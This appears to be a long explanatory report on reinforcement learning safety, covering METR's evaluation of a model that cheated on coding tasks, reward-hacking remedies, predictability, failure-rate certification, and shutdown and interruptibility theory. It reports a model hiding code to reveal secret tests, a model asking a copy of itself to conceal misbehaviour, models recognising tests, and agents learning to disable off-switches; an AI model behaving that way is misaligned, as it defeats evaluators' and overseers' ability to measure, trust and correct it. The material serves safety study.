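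In June 2026, cheating spoiled an attempt to measure a new model's capability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its *time horizon*. This is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

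| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The lowest figure is based on the assumption that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the highest on the assumption that cheating is as good as doing the work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals. According to Transformer, the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6.

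METR's result doesn't show what caused the cheating. Training on checkable rewards is an obvious possible cause, but METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also change how often a model cheats. METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and that the public should not treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

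### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy is a better reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that extra data brings rapidly shrinking gains. Fresh data may be worth more. If developers split the training into $k$ stages that each cover the same distance, and retrain the reward model on new comparisons between stages, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra true reward of

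$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

In the example with $\beta=0.4$, retraining once, halfway through ($k=2$), would raise the reward at $d=4.5$ from 1.79 to about 3.0. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after retraining, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model improved the true reward no more than stopping training early did, although they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

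A second approach is to treat the reward as uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes weaker updates wherever the reward is likely to be wrong. One way to detect unreliable rewards is to train several reward models and subtract a penalty when their scores differ. Suppose three models score a plain answer 2, 2 and 2, and a flashy one 6, 1 and 1. The flashy answer has the higher average, 2.7, but it falls to about 1.5 once the developer subtracts half the standard deviation, while the plain answer stays at 2. If all three models overrate flashy answers by the same amount, the penalty will be zero. This may be why, as Aouad and colleagues report, earlier work found that such groups of models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

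*Inverse reward design* applies the same caution to rewards that people write by hand. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. If the designer of the dish robot's reward wasn't thinking of cats, the robot should be unsure what the reward implies about cats and keep away from them. (The off-switch game uses similar uncertainty to give a machine a reason to let people stop it.) *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that inverse reward design avoids side effects "to some degree". Leike and colleagues called the results promising but noted that they came from toy problems.

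A learner with a general side-effect penalty receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,D(s_t,b_t)$$

where $b_t$ is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing, and $D$ measures the damage. In a version called relative reachability, $D$ depends on how much harder it has become to reach states that were within reach from $b_t$. Pushing the Sokoban box across open floor then costs little, because the learner can push it back, but pushing it into a corner costs a lot. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) looks instead at tasks that people may set later. A robot that has broken the vase can't carry flowers in it next week. These ideas suit small worlds, where a program can work out what is still reachable. In a house, the robot would need a model of nearly everything in it, and the designer would still have to guess $\lambda$.

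The easiest remedy is to change the instructions a model receives in training. The exploration prompts that Çağatan and Zhao tried only delayed the point at which the model settled on the forbidden shortcut. In *inoculation prompting*, developers instead tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. The model will still exploit the grader, because doing so still earns reward, but the hope is that it won't learn to cheat where people haven't given permission.

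### Is this just debugging?

An engineer could reasonably see all these failures as ordinary bugs. Developers can fix the Riverraid simulator, reward short commutes instead of high speeds, move the coin in 2% of levels, and keep the secret tests where the model can't read them. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine flawed rewards did no harm as the networks grew. Software has always done what programmers wrote instead of what they meant, and they have coped by testing it and fixing the bugs they find.

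This describes well what developers do once they have noticed a failure. But training searches for whatever earns the most reward, so after a developer fixes one flaw, the policy may start exploiting another. Fixing an ordinary bug doesn't have this effect. Goal misgeneralisation is also hard to notice. CoinRun's reward contained no error, and the agent's training record was the same as that of an agent that had learned to pursue the coin. The fix was easy only for someone who already suspected that the coin's position mattered.

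Noticing the failure may be the hardest part. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that compare a new policy with a smaller, trusted one. In the best result, a detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 88.9% of the time. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, and guessing would score 50%.

METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and was somewhat reassured by how openly the model did it. It credits OpenAI with closely monitoring its internal use of the model and with not training against the model's written reasoning. Such training would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. But OpenAI's own incident reports describe the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it might worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they could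 have learned to avoid detection.

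## Predicting what a trained system will do and how often it will fail

Developers want to predict three things about a reinforcement learning system: what a training run will produce, what the finished policy will do next, and how often it will fail. Someone who can predict one of these can't necessarily predict the others. For instance, engineers know how often the dish robot swings out its arm, but not when. A developer may correctly forecast a language model's test score without knowing that part of the score will come from cheating.

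### The same training run twice

Training relies on random numbers, which set the network's first weights and the actions it tries. A computer generates them from a starting number, the *seed*, and a different seed can lead to a very different policy. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed so much that someone using a standard statistical test would have concluded they came from two different algorithms. Many papers at the time relied on five runs or fewer. The wide margins of error in the CRAX benchmark of 2026 show that the problem persists.

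Averaging over many seeds helps researchers compare algorithms, but a customer receives a single policy trained from a single seed. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested individual policies, including two that controlled a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit. Both were trained with the same Lagrangian method and the same limit of 25 on the average cost, but one used PPO and the other used a similar algorithm, TRPO. Over 10,000 test episodes, the PPO version exceeded a much looser limit of 100 in 80% of episodes, and the TRPO version never did. With only one seed each, it's impossible to say whether the difference came from the algorithm or from chance. A company that retrains its robot every month therefore has to test every new version, because the previous version's results may not apply to it.

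### Forecasting a score

Developers of large language models can't afford to repeat a full training run ten times. They can fit a curve to the early part of a run and extend it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used an S-shaped curve for the share of problems that a model solves after an amount of computation $C$:

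$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the share at the start, $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, $B=1$, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 10,000 hours of processor time. It should reach 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and the second half followed the forecast closely.

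This is an advance for planning and budgeting, but it forecasts only an average score on problems like those in training. Two models with the same score can differ in which problems they solve and how. The score can also rise smoothly while something nobody is measuring goes wrong. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, for instance, nothing in the flawed reward indicated beforehand that larger networks would start parking their cars on the slip road.

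### Predicting the next five actions

Once training is over, the policy's weights are fixed, but its later actions depend on states that haven't occurred yet. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how well a separate network, the predictor, could forecast them in the box-pushing game Sokoban. They trained agents with four algorithms:

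- *MuZero* and *Thinker* plan explicitly. Before each move, they try out sequences of moves in a learned model of the game.
- *DRC* has no such model, but it plays better when it has more time to compute, as a planner would.
- *IMPALA* reacts to the current position and shows no sign of planning.

The predictor had to predict an agent's next five actions, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. After training on 50,000 recorded moves, it succeeded 40% of the time for MuZero when given only the current position and action, and 87% of the time when also given the line of play that MuZero had explored most. If errors were independent, these rates would correspond to about 83% and 97% for a single action. MuZero usually follows the line it explored most, but it can deviate because it searches again before each move.

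The failures at 40% don't come from randomness in the agent, because Chung and colleagues made every agent take its top-rated action. The standard game also contains no chance events, so anyone with exact copies of the agent and the game could have predicted everything by running them together. The figure shows how little one particular observer could work out. People may be even worse at predicting an agent. Chung and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Kandul and colleagues in which people predicted other people's performance better than an AI agent's.

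Running a copy of the agent is also practical if a good simulator exists. For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers ran the policy for five steps in a learned model of the game and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the learned model was nearly exact. The researchers then degraded the model in one of three ways: they made its network much smaller, had the game ignore a quarter of the agent's moves, or displayed the character up to one square from its true position. Simulation generally lost more accuracy than plan reading. An agent in a poor simulator encounters positions unlike any in its training and may act differently there, whereas a plan can contain the right next moves even if some details of the position are wrong.

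The agents' internal activity was less informative when it contained no explicit plan. For DRC and IMPALA, it moderately improved forecasts of actions but didn't help predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five moves. The tile had no effect on the reward, so the networks had probably learned to ignore it. This is a problem for safety, because a harm that the designers left out of the reward has no effect on it either, and a network may learn to ignore that too. A predictor that uses the dish robot's internal activity might forecast its route but not that it will hit the vase in its way.

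Forecasts could let people stop an agent before it does damage, but Chung and colleagues warn about false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a predictor catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Over a million actions, it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

### Training a policy to be predictable

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a policy no reason to be easy to predict. Some algorithms even pay it for acting randomly, because this helps exploration. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, add a penalty for unpredictability. They measure it by *entropy*, which is zero when an outcome is certain and rises as the outcome becomes harder to guess. A fair coin toss has an entropy of about 0.69. The entropy rate $\bar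 h^\pi$ is the average entropy of the next state, given the current one:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-k\,\bar h^\pi,\qquad \bar h^\pi=-\sum_{s}d_\pi(s)\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'|s)\log P_\pi(s'|s)$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in state $s$ in the long run, $P_\pi(s'|s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy, and $k$ sets how much return the designer will give up for predictability. If the dish robot chooses at random whether to go left or right around the table, that choice adds 0.69 at that point, and if it always goes left, it adds nothing.

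The penalty depends on the policy's randomness, which makes it awkward to use as a reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace it with the entropy of the world's response to each action. They prove that a deterministic policy that minimises this substitute also minimises the true entropy rate. In practice, the learner trains a model to predict the next state and computes the penalty from the model's errors.

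They added the penalty to PPO and trained three simulated robots ten times for each value of $k$. The table shows how the return and the typical error of one-step predictions changed relative to plain PPO. The errors are calculated from the published entropy rates, which average the logarithm of the squared error.

| Robot | Return, $k=0.05$ | Return, $k=0.25$ | Return, $k=0.5$ | Error, $k=0.05$ | Error, $k=0.25$ | Error, $k=0.5$ |
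|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | +9% | −43% | −61% | −36% | −68% | −74% |
| Ant | +6% | −47% | −60% | −12% | −93% | −97% |
| HalfCheetah | −1% | +10% | −14% | −24% | −45% | −59% |

The small gains in return are well within the spread between runs. A light penalty thus made behavior somewhat more predictable without clearly reducing return, while a heavy one cut returns on Walker and Ant by more than half. Ant's runs lasted longer under the heavy penalty but stayed within a tiny range of positions and angles, so the robot probably became predictable partly by moving less. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe their results as near-optimal, which fits the light penalties better than the heavy ones. The effect on return also depends on the algorithm. A version built on a different algorithm, SAC, earned high returns on Ant and HalfCheetah with low entropy, but the comparison doesn't include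 plain SAC, so it doesn't show how the penalty affected return.

Predictable driving isn't necessarily safe. On a simulated motorway, the penalty made cars slow down and stop overtaking, and their runs lasted longer. At a roundabout, it made them keep a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty and driving fast got them through it sooner.

The penalty also covers uncertainty from the learner's surroundings. In a small grid world with moving obstacles, the learner could flip a switch to stop them, which slightly reduced its reward. Plain PPO steered around the obstacles, while the penalised learner consistently switched them off. This is sensible in a grid world, but in a home the same objective would favour shutting children and pets out of the kitchen, because they are the least predictable things there.

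### What a clean test record proves

For many purposes, people can live without knowing a policy's next action if they know how often it fails. The simplest way to find out is to run it many times and count. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

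$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if a system completes 3,000 test episodes without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%. Even a rate that low can mean many failures if the system is used often enough.

| Episodes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
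|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To show that a system will fail at most once in a million uses, a tester needs more than a million test episodes. The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound from testing, or even zero, but the test results can't show that.

If the tester sees $k$ failures in $N$ episodes, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding bound. It looks for the failure rate at which a result this good would have only a small probability $\delta$:

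$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i}=\delta$$

With $k=0$ this is the rule of three again. A single failure in 3,000 episodes raises the bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

Test trips can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 failure-free trips were 100 trips in each of 30 homes, and the robot fails in any home with deep carpet. The tester has then sampled only 30 homes, so the robot could still fail in up to about 10% of all homes.

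### Searching for rare failures

Testers can reduce the number of episodes by looking for trouble. If a wet floor occurs on one trip in 100, they can wet the floor in half of the tests and correct for this afterwards by weighting each failure:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{test}}(x_i)}$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and the fraction compares how common the conditions $x_i$ are in use and in testing. Suppose the robot fails in 20 of 500 wet tests and in none of 500 dry ones. Each wet failure has a weight of 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 0.04%. A thousand ordinary trips would probably have shown no failures.

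This only works if the testers know which conditions are likely to cause failures. In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict this using data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They then used the network to choose the starting conditions in which the finished agent was most likely to fail, and found failures in far fewer episodes than with random testing. The approach relies on the finished agent failing in roughly the same conditions as the earlier versions.

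Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, search for the line between safe and unsafe conditions. They study policies for industrial plants, where the conditions $x$ include sensor noise, delays and gradual drift. A statistical model predicts the policy's safety score $\mu(x)$, with an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, and a score below $h=0.8$ counts as a failure. The next test is the one with the highest value of

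$$-|\mu(x)-h|+\beta\,\sigma(x)+\gamma\,w(x)$$

The first term gives more weight to conditions near the line, the middle term to those where the model is uncertain, and $w(x)$ to those common in use. The search took about 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 185 for the rival method that needed the fewest and about 300 for two others. Because the search deliberately picks conditions likely to cause trouble, its results can't serve directly as a failure rate. Jang and colleagues therefore measure the rate on new conditions, sampled as they would occur in use.

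A third option is to extrapolate from near misses. Suppose that in 3,000 trips the robot came within 30 cm of the stairs 300 times, within 20 cm 30 times and within 10 cm three times. Each 10 cm makes the event ten times rarer, so the robot would be expected to reach the edge 0.3 times in 3,000 trips, or once in 10,000. Erik Jones and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They calculated how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer to each prompt in a small test set, then used the highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts. The forecasts could hold for up to a thousand times as many prompts as in the test. But near misses can only help predict failures that develop gradually. They would not reveal a software fault that sends the robot straight over the edge.

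### What certification methods promise

Several recent methods turn such tests into a formal certificate. One of them, CORE-RL, is for buyers who can't inspect a policy because the seller keeps it secret. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its cost budget, so a policy can't pass by ending every episode early. GS and colleagues run 10,000 independent episodes and use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at 90% confidence, adjusting for testing several conditions at once. The policy passes if this bound is at most 5%.

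Only two of the twelve policies passed under normal conditions. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of episodes, but it didn't pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. The 5% threshold is still generous, because a robot that makes ten trips a day could fail every other day and pass.

CORE-RL also certifies a minimum average return, but this guarantee is much less useful because it depends on the range of possible returns. For one policy with an average return of 26, the calculation allowed for a range of about 20,000, so the certified minimum was −274.

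DEPLOY-RL makes a decision about each policy: deploy it, reject it, or abstain and leave the plant to a conventional controller. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions expected in use. The procedure has three steps:

1. A network, the certifier, estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the policy is unsafe from the results of the search.
2. The operator checks the certifier on 500 other policies whose safety is known, and sorts its underestimates by size. The 451st smallest becomes the safety margin $q$.
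3. The policy goes into use if $\hat p+q\le 0.05$. The operator rejects it if $\hat p>0.05$ and abstains in all other cases.

Jang and colleagues prove that the probability of deploying an unsafe policy is then at most 10%. The proof assumes that the new policy comes from the same population as the 500, that nobody reuses data between the steps, and that the certifier doesn't change. The population in their experiment was about 18 combinations of training settings with 28 seeds each, so the guarantee would not cover a policy from a new algorithm.

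The 10% limit applies to all the policies the operator examines. If the rule deploys only one policy in five, half of those deployed could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, only 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the other methods.

A failure rate doesn't show in which states a policy is safe. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, try to provide both the rate and the safe states. They record 1,000 runs, label each as safe or unsafe, and use a network to compress every state into a short list of numbers. In this compressed space they draw two boundaries around the safe region, one strict and one lenient. States between the boundaries may or may not be safe, so the policy gets more training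 from starting points that lead to them.

The mathematics extends the rule of three. If a boundary has $m$ adjustable numbers and $k$ of the $N$ runs violate it, the violation rate is below $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ provided that

$$\binom{k+m-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+m-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta$$

With $m=1$ and no violations, this is $(1-\epsilon)^N\le\delta$. A more detailed boundary (larger $m$) weakens the guarantee. After 1,000 runs without a violation, the bound on $\epsilon$ at 99.9% confidence is 0.7% with $m=1$ but about 5% with $m=33$.

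After the targeted training, the simulated four-legged robot's violation rate was between 9% and 18%, compared with 11% to 41% before. Ordinary further training left it between 20% and 45%. The targeted training helped, but a robot that may break its safety rule on up to 18% of runs is still too unreliable to release. Prashant and Easwaran also calculate their bounds with a simplified formula, which gives a bound of zero when $m=1$ and there are no violations. No finite number of runs can justify a bound of zero, so the published figures may be somewhat too favourable.

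Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, look at the paths a policy takes. If neither the policy nor the world contains any randomness, each state leads to exactly one next state. Such a system can still be hard to predict, because two nearly identical starting points may lead to very different places. They measure how fast neighbouring paths separate by an exponent $\sigma$. If it is at most $\sigma_{\max}$ throughout a region, two paths that start there a distance $\Delta_0$ apart are, after $T$ steps, at most this far apart:

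$$\Delta_T\le e^{\sigma_{\max}T}\,\Delta_0$$

With $\sigma_{\max}=0.02$, a difference of 1 mm grows to less than 3 mm over 50 steps. With $\sigma_{\max}=0.1$, it can grow to 15 cm, enough to change which side of a door frame the robot ends up on.

They also start the policy from many random positions and record where it finishes. Ideally, every path ends at the goal. If many end behind the sofa, they restart the policy there and count how often it gets out, to tell a slow route from a trap. Nasir and Zenati report that this revealed serious flaws in policies whose rewards looked good. The method needs a model of the world that can start from any point on a grid, and their agent's state is only its position, two numbers. The guarantee also requires the highest $\sigma$ anywhere in the region, but the program estimates $\sigma$ only between neighbouring grid points, so it could miss a narrow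 band where paths diverge.

### When use differs from the test

All of these certificates rely on the assumption that the tests are representative of later use. This is the assumption most likely to fail, although Prashant and Easwaran call it "trivial".

CORE-RL's results show how much a policy's failure rate can depend on the conditions it runs in. One policy, which steers a simulated robot to a goal, passed the test with failures in 2.9% of episodes. With moderate random noise in its motors, it still failed in only 3.0%. With noise in its sensors as well, it failed in 68%. The original certificate was still correct, but only for the original conditions. CORE-RL deals with this by repeating the test at several noise levels and reporting the range in which the policy passes. This is useful as long as conditions in use change in ways the tester tried.

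In DEPLOY-RL, the share of deployed policies that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when conditions differed from the stated ones by 10%, and to 19.4%, almost twice the promised limit, when they differed by 30%. Repeated recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but the operator first has to notice the change and collect new results. An opponent who seeks out a policy's weaknesses, as the attackers of KataGo did, causes even more failures. Jang and colleagues say that their guarantees are relative to the simulator, and recommend checking the simulator against the real plant.

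If a system can tell that it is being tested, the tests may be unrepresentative even when every visible condition matches those in use. In a simple case, Leike and colleagues' absent-supervisor world, the learner took the forbidden shortcut only when the supervisor was away, so no number of tests with the supervisor present would have revealed it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, if some detail that affects what the policy does differs between testing and use.

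Language models can pick up such details from text. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves well in those because it recognises them. Then only 300 of 3,000 tests without a failure are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound. The tester usually doesn't know which case applies, and can't find out by running more tests of the same kind.

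To collect evidence from real use, Jang and colleagues suggest a "shadow mode", in which the new policy receives live data and proposes actions while the old controller runs the plant. This removes the initial difference between test and real conditions, but the proposals have no effect, so the operator can't see how the policy handles the results of its own actions without letting it act.

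## Stopping, correcting and limiting a system

Testing cannot rule out every failure, so people need a way to stop a system while it is acting. It is easy to fit a robot with a stop button or to end a program, but a system that learns from reward may learn to keep people from stopping it.

### Why a stop costs reward

If someone stops the dish robot halfway to the sink, it loses the reward for that dish and for every dish after it. A policy that makes stops less likely, perhaps by avoiding the room where the button is, earns a higher average return, so training favours it. This can happen without a survival instinct, as long as the learner has experienced stops in training or can predict them.

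A learner can also have an incentive to get itself shut down. Leike and colleagues point out that this happens when shutdown gives a return of zero and the learner expects a negative return from carrying on.

In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved a general version of the argument, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects without a shutdown to the one it expects with a shutdown will reliably prevent the button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it to be pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after the button is or isn't pressed, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural remedies give up this assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk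 but drops it when he asks.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The rewards were set correctly, but the robot learned from the interruptions as if they were part of the task.

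Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy, and not as an event in the world. During the interruption, a fixed policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, such as "stop moving", chooses the actions. The robot's overall behaviour is then

$$\pi_\theta(a|s)=\theta_t\,I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a|s)+\left(1-\theta_t\,I(s)\right)\pi(a|s)$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's own policy. $I(s)$ is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 if not, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the robot obeys the press. A learner is *safely interruptible* if $\theta_t$ can rise to 1 and $\pi$ still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

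Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of what an action is worth. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the action the robot takes, which during an interruption is the one $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ selects.

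Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with two options and $\gamma=0.5$. The first gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, and nobody interrupts it. The second gives a reward of 1 at every step but leads to a state where a person may force an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, the options are worth 1.8 and 2. If the person steps in at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and picks the first option, avoiding the state where a person can interrupt it. Q-learning still values the second option at 2, because the best next action in that state gives a reward of 1, so it keeps returning there.

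A small change to Sarsa's update fixes the algorithm. The modified version replaces $a_{t+1}$ with a new action sampled from the learner's own policy, even if $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ chose the action actually taken.

The proofs for both algorithms rest on several assumptions:

- The task has finitely many states, and the learner can reach each of them from any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.
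- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its random moves gradually die out.
- The designers have written a correct reward.

The requirement to keep exploring has an awkward consequence. If the robot always obeyed the button, it might never finish exploring the places where people press it, so it has to ignore some presses early on. One schedule that satisfies the theorem is

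$$\theta=1-\frac{c'}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $n(s)$ counts visits to state $s$. With $c'=1$, the robot ignores every press on its first visit to a state, one in ten on the hundredth and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. A smaller $c'$ makes the button more dependable but slows exploration. An emergency stop has to work the first time, so many real machines will fall outside the theorem.

Throwing away the interrupted runs isn't a good alternative, because if people press the button whenever a plate is about to fall, the remaining data will contain few falling plates and the robot won't learn to keep plates from falling. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) instead proposes continuing the run in a simulation after the press, so that the robot still receives the reward it would have earned. With several robots, stopping one also changes what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility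 for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to this case and gives each robot its own interruption schedule.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible, and named methods that search directly for a policy as a doubtful case. Leike and colleagues say that policy-gradient methods, which belong to this group, are not safely interruptible in their standard form, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. Most of the algorithms that train language models, including PPO, are policy-gradient methods.

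### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues tested these predictions in a small simulated warehouse. The direct way to the goal passes through a cell that, half the time, holds the learner in place until the episode ends, while it loses 1 point per step. The learner can take a detour to press a button that disables this mechanism. Pressing the button gives the highest visible reward. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the extra steps of the detour lower it.

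A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, went straight through the corridor and risked being stopped. The theory predicted this difference, but it amounts to only 4 points in the plotted results, so someone who looked only at scores could easily miss it.

Rainbow's result also depended on how it was coded. The interruption replaces the learner's move, "left", with "up", which runs into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to alter their code so that Rainbow learned from "up". Learning from "left" would have taught it that moving left in that cell often fails, and it would again have treated the interruption as part of the task.

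Acting as if nobody will interrupt can also cause problems. A robot due for maintenance at 2 a.m. shouldn't pick up a full tray at 1:59, but a learner that expects no interruptions has no reason to wait. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled stops might require a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to counter a system's resistance to shutdown. Designers can compensate the system for the reward it loses, make it act as if the shutdown will never happen, or make it uncertain about its own objective. Safe interruptibility resembles the second approach, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) develops the third.

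In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to get the best result for the human and treats the human's decision as evidence of what that result is.

Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4.

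| Robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | $0.6\times 2-0.4\times 2=0.4$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a human who is always right | $0.6\times 2+0.4\times 0=1.2$ |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human to allow or block the action is never worse than the robot's other choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because a perfectly rational human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

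People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6\,(1-e)\times 2-0.4\,e\times 2=1.2-2e$$

This beats acting at once only while $e$ is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot gives the good outcome a probability $p$ of at least one half, acting is worth $4p-2$ and waiting $2p-2e$, so the robot should wait only if

$$e<1-p$$

In words, it should defer while the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

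Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a version in which the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage of waiting is then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human clearly favours better actions. The second is what the robot would lose if the human pressed the switch at random. The first term is small for a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, because there is little doubt that the car should drive safely and the toddler's choices provide very little information, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

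Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, criticise the bell curve and the assumed pattern of human error as unrealistic, and extend the analysis without them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note another limit of the model, in which the robot can learn about $U$ only from the human's choice. A robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

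### Confident and wrong

The robot compares $e$ with its own estimate of $p$, and that estimate may be wrong. If it puts $p$ at 0.99, it will stop deferring to anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Suppose the true value of $p$ is 0.6 and the human errs 5% of the time. Waiting would be worth 1.1, but the robot acts at once, which is worth only 0.4.

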